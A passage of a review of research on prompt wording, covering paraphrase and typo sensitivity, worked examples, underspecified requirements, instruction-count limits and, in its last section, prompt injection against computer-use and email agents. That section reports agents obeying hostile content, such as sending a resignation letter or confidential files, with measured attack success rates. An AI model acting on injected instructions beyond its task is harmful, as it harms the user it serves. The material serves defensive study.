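Prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities also tended to produce better accuracy. The correlation was 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.337 for LLaMA-2-13B. A developer who can see these probabilities could use them to spot a poor prompt without labelled examples, though the correlation for LLaMA-2-13B is too weak to rely on.

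Pecher and colleagues also trained probes, one for each layer of the model. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from a model's internal activity. On multiple-choice questions, the probes were about 10% less accurate when the model was given a minimal prompt, and their accuracy varied more. The prompt made little difference on sentiment and news topics. The multiple-choice result partly contradicts the paper's opening argument that models can complete the task internally whatever the prompt, and fail only when they write the answer. A vague prompt seems to affect some of the earlier processing too.

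#### Where clear instructions did worse

Instructions didn't always help. On AG News, minimal prompts did better than instruction prompts for every model under the first scoring method. Minimal prompts also sometimes did better on all three classification datasets with LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B. In several cases, the instruction prompts had the larger spread. Most of these exceptions involved base models, which have no special training in following instructions. Pecher and colleagues suggest that small or old models may struggle with longer prompts, and that some models may have already seen the test data.

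The AG News prompts may be part of the problem. They call each news article a "sentence", and one puts the label "Topic:" both before and after the article. A longer instruction has more room for such mistakes.

Adding two worked examples per label helped more consistently than any other remedy, especially in instruction-tuned models. It improved both kinds of prompt, but minimal prompts with examples still didn't match instruction prompts when the models wrote their answers freely. Calibration, which measures a model's preference for certain labels on an empty input and corrects for it, was almost as good but less consistent. Combining it with examples added little, so both may correct the same problem.

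Pecher and colleagues reworded whole prompts and left changes to individual words or characters for future work. Their results therefore don't show how well a clear prompt would protect a model against the typos, synonyms and deletions that Zheng and colleagues used.

### Why extra cues could help

A plausible explanation is that a detailed prompt often indicates the task in several ways, through the instruction, the list of permitted answers, the output format and the examples. If a change damages one of these, the others still indicate the task.

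A toy case shows how this could work. The numbers are invented, and no experiment has fitted them to a model. Suppose a model must choose between the intended reading of a prompt and some other reading. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of the intended reading divided by the probability of the other one, so zero means an even chance. Let the log-odds be −0.5 before the model takes any cues into account, and let each cue add 1. With k cues, the probability of the intended reading is

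p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.5 − k))

Losing one cue then has these effects:

| Cues in the prompt | Probability with all cues | Probability after losing one | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 5 |

A model with only one cue goes from probably right to probably wrong when it loses that cue, but losing one of four cues barely matters. This fits the results for worked examples in PromptRobust, where the attack could damage the instruction but not the examples.

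The toy case also shows the limits of redundancy. An attacker who removes three of the four cues lowers the probability to 0.62, and one who removes all four lowers it to 0.38, the same as if the prompt had started with only one cue and lost it. Redundancy protects best against a single accidental change. It also protects less when the cues depend on each other. For example, an output format that refers to "the categories above" is of little use without the categories.

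Extra text can also mislead the model. Every cue in the toy case raises the log-odds, but a badly chosen example or a contradictory formatting rule would lower them.

### How reliable are worked examples?

Qin and colleagues tested the effect of examples by looking inside the model's handling of a question. They masked the words of multiple-choice questions in every combination and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer, v, each time. From these they calculated interactions, which are effects that appear only when certain words occur together. For the two words "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the interaction is

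I = v(both words) − v("green" alone) − v("hand" alone) + v(neither)

If the words simply added their separate contributions, as the cues do in the toy case, I would be zero.

Qin and colleagues then changed minor formatting in the surrounding template, such as capitals and separators, and checked whether the strongest interactions in the question stayed the same. Their sensitivity score is the average size of the change in an interaction, divided by the mean of its sizes before and after. A score of 0 means no change, and 2 is the maximum. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even the lowest score is equivalent to an interaction shrinking to less than a quarter of its size.

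A high score doesn't necessarily mean wrong answers. In the cases Qin and colleagues plotted, 60–80% of the strong interactions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. The score falls as answers become more consistent, so it has some practical meaning, but it also reflects changes a user would never see.

Worked examples lowered the score in every model tested, and in most models the first example made the largest difference. Instruction tuning and larger size generally lowered the score too. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts, scored higher than ordinary models, even with a similar number of active parameters. Qin and colleagues found the same patterns on open-ended tasks with paraphrased and reordered instructions.

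Most of the improvement was in interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words were the most sensitive to begin with and hardly improved. If these correspond to complicated conditions in a task, an example may help a model recognise the kind of task without making it much less sensitive to wording in difficult cases. Qin and colleagues didn't test this directly.

Other evidence on model size and training is more mixed. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) found that sensitivity to paraphrases fell sharply as Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on one fixed instruction reduced sensitivity by 54–71% in the two smaller models, but had no reliable effect on the largest. In a separate test of product searches, changing only the scoring method changed whether fine-tuning seemed to make the model more sensitive.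 *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models still do worse on valid phrasings that weren't in their training data.

Examples were a less reliable protection in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that adds errors and rewordings to existing benchmarks. These are the losses in percentage points for two kinds of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

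| Model | Typos, no examples | Typos, with examples | Quotation marks, no examples | Quotation marks, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 18.3 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-8b | 8.5 | 8.8 | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-4b | 9.3 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.3-70b | 7.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama3.1-70b | 7.1 | 5.9 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.3 | 5.9 | 21.6 | 22.5 |

Adding examples reduced the harm from typos in four of the six models, but it increased the harm from stray quotation marks at the start and end of the prompt in four of the six. Some of the improvements are also doubtful. Llama3.1-8b, for instance, lost fewer points to typos with examples, but the examples had already lowered its accuracy on clean prompts from 43% to 33%.

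It isn't clear why the results of Romanou and colleagues differ so much from those of Pecher and colleagues. Romanou and colleagues damaged the questions more than the instructions, and an example can't restore a damaged question. They also accepted an answer only if the model put it inside a special tag, so some of the losses may be formatting failures. Developers who want to use examples as protection should test them on the model and the kinds of error that matter to them, since the average effect could be misleading.

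### Newer models and precise requirements

Romanou and colleagues also tested two commercial models from 2025, giving them no worked examples but a fixed instruction that specified exactly how to present their answers. Under the most harmful of six word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5 lost 9.3. Under the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase, they lost 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to these changes.

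The word-level changes were severe. By default, the software gave every word a 50% chance of a typo, which produces far more typos than most careless users would make. Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points and GPT-5 lost 9.3 under these conditions, so both models seem to cope with typos fairly well. Random runs of spaces lowered Opus 4.5's score more than typos did. Combining changes can do much more harm, and some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the MMLU benchmark by up to about 45%.

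Reasoning step by step helped Opus 4.5 answer more questions correctly but made it only slightly more robust. The three most harmful word-level changes lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 2.8 points without it.

The clearest evidence that precision isn't enough comes from a study that includes several models released in 2026. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models short questions to answer in an exact number of words, and varied only how they expressed that requirement. Their main results cover eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered 100 questions three times under each wording:

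| Wording of the requirement | Answers with the right number of words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

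All six sentences specify the requirement completely, and people agreed on what it was. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because a second run of the plain positive wording gave 49.2%, almost the same as the first.

Negative wording is only part of the explanation. In a test on nine models, the plain positive sentence succeeded 54.9% of the time and a longer positive one 48.2%. A positive sentence with the number at the end succeeded 36.7% of the time, close to the 33.8% for the worst negative wording. For this kind of requirement, a short, direct sentence with the number near the start seems to work best. That may not hold for other requirements, since wording changed the results in a different direction when Zhan and colleagues asked for a particular data format.

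The redundancy explanation doesn't fit this result well. It assumes the model is unsure what the task is, but these models may have understood the requirement and failed to carry it out. Counting words while writing is hard for a model that produces one token at a time. Zhan and colleagues turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning and limited every answer to 120 tokens, so the models had little room to draft and count. The gap between wordings might shrink if they had more.

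The best model also depended on the wording. Under the instruction "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and 24.1% of the model pairs with a clear order swapped places. A test that uses only one clear wording can therefore misidentify the most reliable model.

### The average wording and the worst one

A low spread across ten ordinary wordings doesn't show how bad the worst wording is. Suppose one wording in 100 makes a model fail. A researcher who tries ten at random has a 90% chance of missing every bad one, but an attacker who tries 200 has an 87% chance of finding at least one.

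PromptRobust gives some idea of how much more an adversarial search lowers accuracy than ordinary rewording does. On MMLU, task-oriented prompts without examples lost an average of 25% of their accuracy under the search. Pecher and colleagues used instruction prompts that were about as explicit, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, varied by only 2–3% across rewordings. The two studies used different models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the search. Newer models may be more resistant. GPT-4 lost only 8% on average across all the datasets, but Zhu and colleagues attacked it with prompts they had found by searching for weaknesses in ChatGPT, and never ran a search against GPT-4 itself.

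Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured the worst case among natural paraphrases. They wrote ten paraphrases of each of a set of varied user requests, and checked by hand that each one was fluent and kept its meaning. Another model then estimated how often the answers would beat those of GPT-4. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the average score of the worst paraphrase fell as the number of available wordings rose:

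| Wordings available | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the worst wording | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that ten paraphrases are enough because the scores level off. The decline slows, but the eleventh wording still lowered scores by another half a point. An attacker can try far more than eleven wordings and doesn't have to keep the prompt fluent.

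The 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat comes from this experiment. Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst wording separately for each request, so no single style of prompt was 45 points worse than another. Some of the gap may also be due to chance. If a model's answers or the judge's verdicts vary randomly, the lowest of eleven scores will tend to be well below the average even when wording has no effect.

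Bad wordings were hard to predict. The worst paraphrase for one model was rarely the worst for all the others, and perplexity had no consistent relationship with performance. When Cao and colleagues showed models the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would produce a better answer, the models chose correctly only 50–59% of the time. This makes it difficult to write a prompt that avoids every bad wording, but it hinders an attacker less, because the attacker can try many wordings and keep one that makes the model fail.

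When Llama-2-70B-chat rewrote the requests to try to improve them, its average score fell from 29.2 to 15.7 and its worst score fell from 9.4 to 1.0. The models tested date from 2023, and current ones are probably much better at rewriting, but the result is a reason for caution about Zheng and colleagues' untested suggestion that developers rewrite suspicious prompts.

Cao and colleagues got better results from voting, in which they ran all eleven wordings and averaged the model's probabilities for each next token, so the answer no longer depended on which wording the user had chosen. With voting, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 31.4, slightly above its average without voting and far above its worst case. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 17.3, above its worst case of 4.8 but below its average of 24.0. Voting also multiplies the computation needed, and it relies on paraphrases that preserve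 the user's meaning. If an attacker has already changed the meaning of the prompt, the paraphrases would keep the changed meaning.

Training can also directly target the wording on which a model scores worst, though the gains so far are modest. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports worst-case scores 0.5 to 4 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

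## How much should a prompt spell out?

A prompt should spell out what the model doesn't do by default and what would have serious consequences if done wrong. If a prompt leaves out a requirement, the model is less likely to meet it, and its behaviour is more likely to change with the next version. But stating everything also causes problems, because models neglect some requirements when a prompt contains many.

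*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on both points. It studies underspecification, which means leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that inconsistent behaviours would all comply with it. Omissions matter more in a developer's prompt than in a single question to a chatbot. Someone asking a question can ask again if the answer lacks something, but a developer's prompt has to work for many users whose requests the developer never sees.

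### Sixty requirements, stated and unstated

Yang and colleagues drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining Python code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They took about a third of the requirements from prompts that developers had published. They got the rest by using GPT-4o to brainstorm possible failures and criticise other models' answers, and kept a suggestion if at least one of three human annotators thought it important.

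Each requirement had a validator, either a short program or a language model following a written checklist. A human reviewed 1,095 of the validators' verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

Each prompt stated 10 consecutive requirements from the task's list of 20, starting one requirement later than the previous prompt and wrapping round at the end of the list. Each requirement therefore appeared in half of the prompts, which allowed a direct comparison between prompts with and without it. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, all now old.

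On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. The largest drop was 93.1 points. Even so, in 41.1% of cases models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their answers. How often this happened depended on the kind of requirement:

| Kind of requirement | Cases in which models met it reliably without being told |
|---|---|
| About format | 70.7% |
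| Taken from developers' published prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Applies only to some requests | 22.9% |
| Found by criticising models' answers | 21.5% |

Developers seem to write down much of what models would do anyway and miss special cases. Only 14.3% of the requirements from published prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the whole list.

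The 41.1% figure is probably too high, because the list includes easy requirements, such as writing the product description in English. The validators also counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. If only one travel request in 50 involved a visa, a model that never mentioned visas would still score 98%. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models reliably met only 25.1% of unstated requirements.

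Models also met unstated requirements less consistently. Across prompts, the standard deviation in how often they did so was 8.9 points, more than double that for stated requirements. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts between them. Without the conflicting ones, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and 7 to 8 points for unstated ones (the paper gives both 7.1 and 7.9). These prompts differed in which other requirements they contained, so the result concerns a different kind of sensitivity from the sensitivity to rewording that Pecher and colleagues tested.

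Model updates had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama-3-70B. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it.

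A developer can easily miss such gaps. Yang and colleagues estimate how many answers a developer must read to discover an unstated requirement:

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r × v × d)

Here s is the desired chance of discovering the requirement, r is the share of requests it applies to, v is how often the model violates it on those requests, and d is the chance that the developer notices a violation. If a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model violates it half the time and the developer always notices, the developer needs 29 answers for a 95% chance of discovering it. If the requirement applies to only 2% of requests, the developer needs 299.

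### The cost of stating everything

Putting every requirement in the prompt can make models less likely to meet each one. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met each of them 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama-3.3-70B 79.7%. Scores fell by more than 5 points on over a third of the requirements, and GPT-4o's score for using analogies and examples in code explanations fell by 81.3 points.

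Some of these losses occur because meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet. Yang and colleagues counted two requirements as conflicting if stating one lowered the other's score by more than 5 points, and about 11.4% of pairs conflicted. For example, making an explanation accessible to beginners conflicted with describing error handling and software dependencies.

Other losses look like neglect, where the model skips a requirement that doesn't conflict with anything else in the prompt. Yang and colleagues put the missing analogies in this category. The distinction is blurry, however, because the same list limits explanations to 500 words. A model that has to meet 17 other requirements within that limit may have to drop one, even if no two requirements conflict on their own.

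Other researchers disagree about which cause matters more. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that conflict between instructions was an important reason for the decline as more were added. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gave 15 models up to 12 constraints and found that failures were nearly independent. If constraints had competed, models would have tended to fail one when they met another, making the correlation between failures negative, but the average correlation was slightly positive, at 0.067.

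The two results are compatible, because Vasileva discarded combinations that no answer could satisfy. At 12 constraints, that meant rejecting about 98% of the candidates. Real prompts don't go through this screening, so they probably suffer from both conflict and neglect. A developer can fix a conflict by deciding which requirement takes priority, and can address neglect by using fewer requirements, a better model or several smaller tasks.

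These results don't prove that a prompt stating every requirement is worse than a shorter one, because the model still has to meet the requirements that the shorter one leaves out. Suppose a prompt states 10 of 20 requirements, and the model meets those between 85% and 98.7% of the time. If it meets the other 10 22.6 percentage points less often, the average over all 20 is between 74% and 87%. That is no clear improvement on GPT-4o's 85.0% with 19 requirements stated. Leaving out half the requirements at random therefore gains little, and any benefit has to come from choosing which ones to leave out.

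### Letting software choose

Yang and colleagues built two optimisers, programs that search for a better prompt. Both score a candidate prompt by how many of the task's requirements the resulting answers meet, including any the prompt doesn't state.

The Bayesian optimiser decides which requirements to state. It treats each one as a switch and looks for

r* = arg max f(r), with r ∈ {0,1}ⁿ

where r records which of the n requirements are switched on and f(r) is the average score. With 19 requirements there are more than 500,000 combinations. The optimiser tries only nine, using earlier results to choose settings that look promising.

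COPRO-R changes how the prompt states its requirements. It is based on COPRO, an optimiser in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt to raise its score. For the ordinary version, Yang and colleagues had another model mark each answer from 1 to 10, whereas COPRO-R uses the validators. Its rewritten prompts put the requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones and sometimes dropped a few.

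The starting point was 60 prompts with 19 requirements each, which Yang and colleagues ran on Llama-3.3-70B. These are the average scores, with the length of the prompt in tokens:

| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% (342) | 80.3% (299) | 83.5% (303) |
| COPRO | 80.4% (351) | 78.5% (234) | 86.8% (207) |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% (337) | 81.1% (281) | 91.3% (220) |
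| Bayesian | 77.3% (187) | 81.0% (170) | 92.2% (147) |

COPRO-R raised scores by 5.8 points on average and the Bayesian optimiser by 3.8. Yang and colleagues say the Bayesian optimiser also cut the number of tokens by 41–45%, although the token counts they report work out to a cut of 43–51%. The Bayesian optimiser dropped just over half of the requirements on average, including 77.0% of those about format, without lowering the scores. However, most of its gain came from product descriptions, and neither optimiser made a meaningful difference to travel advice.

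COPRO-R may beat ordinary COPRO mostly because it uses more computation, since running all the validators takes more than asking for a single score. When Yang and colleagues gave both the same budget on code explanations, ordinary COPRO scored only 0.2 points lower, though it took 2.8 times as long. They also used the validators to grade the final prompts, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the particular way the validators check each requirement.

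Shorter prompts didn't always score higher. Yang and colleagues also optimised a published prompt with 25 requirements for building websites. The Bayesian optimiser shortened the prompt by 72% and raised the score from 44.1% to 47.4%. COPRO-R made the prompt about 50% longer and reached 53.5%.

### Has the limit moved?

Newer models can follow a far larger number of simple instructions, but they still struggle to satisfy several difficult ones at once. In 2025, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words (*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*). With 500 words, the best model included only 68%. When models failed to follow an instruction, they mostly left the word out altogether, and with around 150 to 200 words to include, they were more likely to miss those late in the list.

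Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. New models included all 500 words. When Arize lengthened the list to 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included 99% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half. The limit for this kind of instruction has risen roughly tenfold in a year.

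However, including a word is about as easy as instructions get. According to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time when that was its only instruction, but wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time. Vasileva's constraints were often harder, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5 satisfied all of them less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Asking models to plan first didn't help, and letting them correct their answers or try five times raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

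A model's score also depends on whether the test counts each instruction separately or requires the model to meet all of them. If a model meets each instruction with probability p, and failures are independent, it meets all k of them with probability pᵏ. A model that is 99% reliable on each of 80 instructions gets all 80 right only 45% of the time, and one that is 95% reliable does so less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 99% in the Arize test but still missed about 50 of the 5,000 words.

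This helps explain why Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a much lower limit with similar rules. Most of Eliav's rules required or banned a word, and five set things like the number of paragraphs and the closing sentence. An answer counted as a success only if it followed every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 94% of the time with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and never with 80. None of the five models succeeded more than 2% of the time with 80 rules. This was true whether the rules were presented as a list, a table or prose.

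A prompt can include more requirements if each applies to only one part of the answer. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft documents under as many as 80 constraints. When each constraint applied to a particular section, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88. When every constraint applied to the whole document, they scored 0.71 and 0.65, despite having far fewer constraints. The two conditions used different documents, so scope may not explain the whole gap.

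Goldstein and colleagues also relied partly on a language model as a judge, and such judges can be too lenient. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test with ten instructions in which a judge model passed 65.7% of answers and a program passed only 21.3%.

Prompts in real products are often long enough for these limits to matter. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. These instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, the best model in that study completely followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

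### What "clear" should mean

Anthropic and OpenAI now recommend shorter prompts for their newest models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming tool, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the instructions had clashed. One request contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests. Neither company gives enough detail for others to check these results.

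This seems to contradict Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026*, which advises users not to assume that the model will infer what they want. The two are consistent if users spell out what the model would otherwise get wrong and leave out what it would do anyway. Anthropic recommends using most of a project's instruction file to describe the project's unexpected pitfalls. OpenAI suggests removing one group of instructions at a time and retesting, while keeping hard constraints, success criteria and limits on what the model may do without approval.

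Conflicting instructions may matter more as models follow prompts more closely. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows longer instructions better than earlier models, but unclear or conflicting guidance can make it stop work early.

A requirement therefore belongs in the prompt if tests show that the model often misses it. It also belongs there if the model meets it today but a failure would do serious harm, because the model might stop meeting it after the next update. The developer can leave out the other requirements but should keep testing for them.

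Here is an invented prompt for a travel adviser, based on requirements from Yang and colleagues' list:

> Give personalised travel advice.
> - Be friendly, casual and enthusiastic.
> - Be clear and engaging.
> - Be sensitive to other cultures.
> - Show enthusiasm for new experiences.
> - Take account of budget, dates and interests.
> - Don't handle bookings.

A developer could revise it like this:

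> Give personalised travel advice.
> - For trips abroad, state the visa and entry rules for each destination.
> - If the weather on the user's dates could disrupt an activity, say so next to that activity.
> - If the user hasn't given dates or a budget, ask before planning the trip.
> - Don't make bookings or take payments.

Models often miss conditional rules like the visa and weather ones, and missing either could ruin a holiday. The question about dates and budget replaces a general instruction that didn't cover missing information. The ban on bookings stays because an unwanted purchase is expensive, even if the model would rarely attempt one. The lines about tone can go if tests confirm that the model is friendly and tactful without them. The optimisers barely improved travel advice, so the developer should compare the two versions on real requests before switching.

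None of this work involved an attacker, and removing requirements could make a prompt either more or less fragile. If the prompt states the visa rule only once, a typo or deleted word there may damage the model's only cue, and PromptRobust suggests that additional cues help. But if the model meets a requirement by default, an attacker has no sentence to damage. Zheng and colleagues' results on complex prompts don't answer this question.

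## Does precise wording help when the material contains hostile instructions?

A specific request makes prompt injection somewhat less likely to succeed, but the risk remains large. In the largest direct comparison, attacks succeeded on an average of 41% of tasks after a general request and 33% after a specific one. Asking the agent only to find information, and not to act on it, made a much larger difference.

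### A rival instruction

Extra cues about the task can make up for a typo in the directive. Prompt injection leaves the directive intact but adds a competing instruction, so the model has to determine whose instruction to follow. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

Extra cues help less here, because a model can understand the user's task and still obey the attacker. Many injections present a harmful action as a step that the user's task requires. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. When two of these agents were run from start to finish, they also completed the user's task every time an attack succeeded.

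A specific request might still help by making the attacker's instruction look out of place. Suppose an agent can read, send and delete a user's email, and one message in the inbox is hostile:

| What the hostile email asks for | If the user said "Deal with my inbox" | If the user said "List the senders of today's unread mail" |
|---|---|---|
| Send its author a document | Looks like an ordinary reply | Outside the task |
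| Pay an attached invoice | Could be part of the task | Outside the task |
| Delete some other messages | Looks like tidying up | Outside the task |
| Leave one sender out of the agent's report | Could be part of the task | Could be part of the task |

The narrow request gives the agent a reason to refuse the first three, but the agent can still send mail if something persuades it to. With the broad request, the agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads, because the user presumably wants it to act on some emails, such as a colleague's request for a file.

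Whether an email is an attack can depend on what the user authorised. An experiment in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) combined two user requests, one read-only and one that permitted action, with two versions of an email that differed in a single clause. Sending a message was wrong under the read-only request and right under the other. Software that inspects only the email has no access to the user's request. Prompt Guard 2, a program for detecting injections, scored 0.59 at telling the two versions of the email apart, where guessing would score 0.5.

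### OpenAI's advice to users

OpenAI recommends that users of its Atlas browser agent make specific requests. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) warns against prompts like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". OpenAI argues that wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent, and that well-defined tasks make attacks harder but don't eliminate the risk. *Understanding prompt injections*, also from OpenAI, repeats the advice. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the night's emails, and the agent then shares the user's bank statements with an attacker.

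OpenAI published no measurements with this advice, and its demonstration shows how a specific request can fail. The company had trained a model to search for attacks that would work on its browser agent, and that model wrote a hostile email. When the user then asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while going through the inbox, sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter, and never wrote the reply.

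Resigning was plainly outside the task, but that didn't stop the agent. One example from a deliberate search for failures doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI had also already released a version of the agent with further training against such attacks. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible. Unlike a careful request, this limits the damage even when the agent obeys the attacker.

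### General and specific requests compared

Liao and colleagues measured the effect of specificity. They wrote nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software with the help of a forum post, and paired each with 24 harmful actions, such as deleting a file or stopping a service. Each task had a general and a specific version, and each injection was written both as code and in plain language, which makes 864 combinations. The injected text claimed that the user's task required the harmful action.

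They started each agent on the page with the injection, ran every combination three times, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. They also tried requests that asked the agent only to find information and left the user to act on it. These are the attack success rates:

| Agent | General request | Specific request | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.8% | 65.5% | 37.0% |
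| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.6% | 37.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.2% | 34.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 34.4% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 47.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 41.4% | 21.1% | 1.4% |
| Operator, user stops harmful steps | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

Operator was an OpenAI agent that asked the user to confirm important actions. The first Operator row simulates a user who always agrees.

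Specific requests lowered the average rate for every agent, by between 1 and 20 percentage points. The results also break down by website and type of injection into 42 comparisons. The rate fell in 36, stayed the same in three and rose in three. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly consistent, but its size varies a lot.

The effect of specific requests also depended on the website. Averaged over the seven rows, they cut the rate from 38% to 24% on a discussion forum, but only from 47% to 43% in a chat program. In the chat tasks, the user told the agent to ask a colleague how to do something and then do it, and the colleague's answer contained the attack. Adding detail probably helps less when the user has told the agent to take instructions from someone who turns out to be hostile.

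A request can be "specific" because it contains more detail or because it grants less authority, and the last column suggests that authority matters more. Five of the seven rates fell to 1.4% or less when the user asked only for information, but GPT-4o still carried out the harmful action in 37% of these cases. The comparison slightly favours information-only requests, because Liao and colleagues tested them only with plain-language injections and would have counted an agent as safe if it passed a harmful instruction on to the user.

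#### A newer and smaller test

All these agents are old. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, adapted 65 of the tasks for newer models and made the injections harder to spot, for example by removing capital letters and giving more believable reasons. They wrote requests at three levels of detail. The percentages they report imply the numbers of tasks in brackets:

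| Request | Example | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Install the package discussed in this thread | 50.0% (7 of 14) | 42.9% (6 of 14) |
| Loose | Install a package that prints coloured text | 46.2% (12 of 26) | 38.5% (10 of 26) |
| Specific | Install version 2.4.0 of the package termcolor | 44.0% (11 of 25) | 36.0% (9 of 25) |

In both models, attacks succeed less often with each step towards more precise wording, but the differences are tiny. If attacks on specific requests had succeeded as often as attacks on generic ones, there would have been one or two more successes per model. Chance could easily account for that. The three groups also contained different mixtures of tasks and attacks, because Seip and colleagues sampled the combinations instead of running all of them.

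The most useful result of this test is that attacks still succeeded on more than a third of the specific requests, even though those requests contained nearly everything the agent needed.

#### What the request leaves open

*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside material. A fully specified request states the action and all its details, such as a request to change an address that includes the new address. Other requests state the action but leave some details to the material, such as "pay the bill in this file", where the file gives the amount and the payee. The most open requests leave the action itself to the material, such as "do everything on my to-do list". *AutoDojo* found that defences worked less well on underspecified tasks. But the categories contain different tasks, so something besides specificity may explain part of the difference.

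The middle category matters because an attacker can change a detail without giving the agent a new task. Seip and colleagues tested this on two 2026 models with Anthropic's standard protections switched on, using ten attacks they considered hard. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a confidential sales report to an address that resembled a colleague's. The user had named the colleague and the report but left the agent to find the address in the mailbox. Including the address in the request would have removed that weakness.

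There is little evidence about the most open-ended requests. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that all five benchmarks it examined used direct tasks, where the agent's next step rarely depends on what it reads. None of them covers a case the survey describes, in which the user authorises the agent to follow instructions it finds and the attacker hides a harmful one among them. OpenAI's advice addresses requests much like this, so its benefit could be larger than the measured differences. The direct evidence so far is mainly one large experiment on old agents and one small experiment on newer ones.

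### Sending vague requests back

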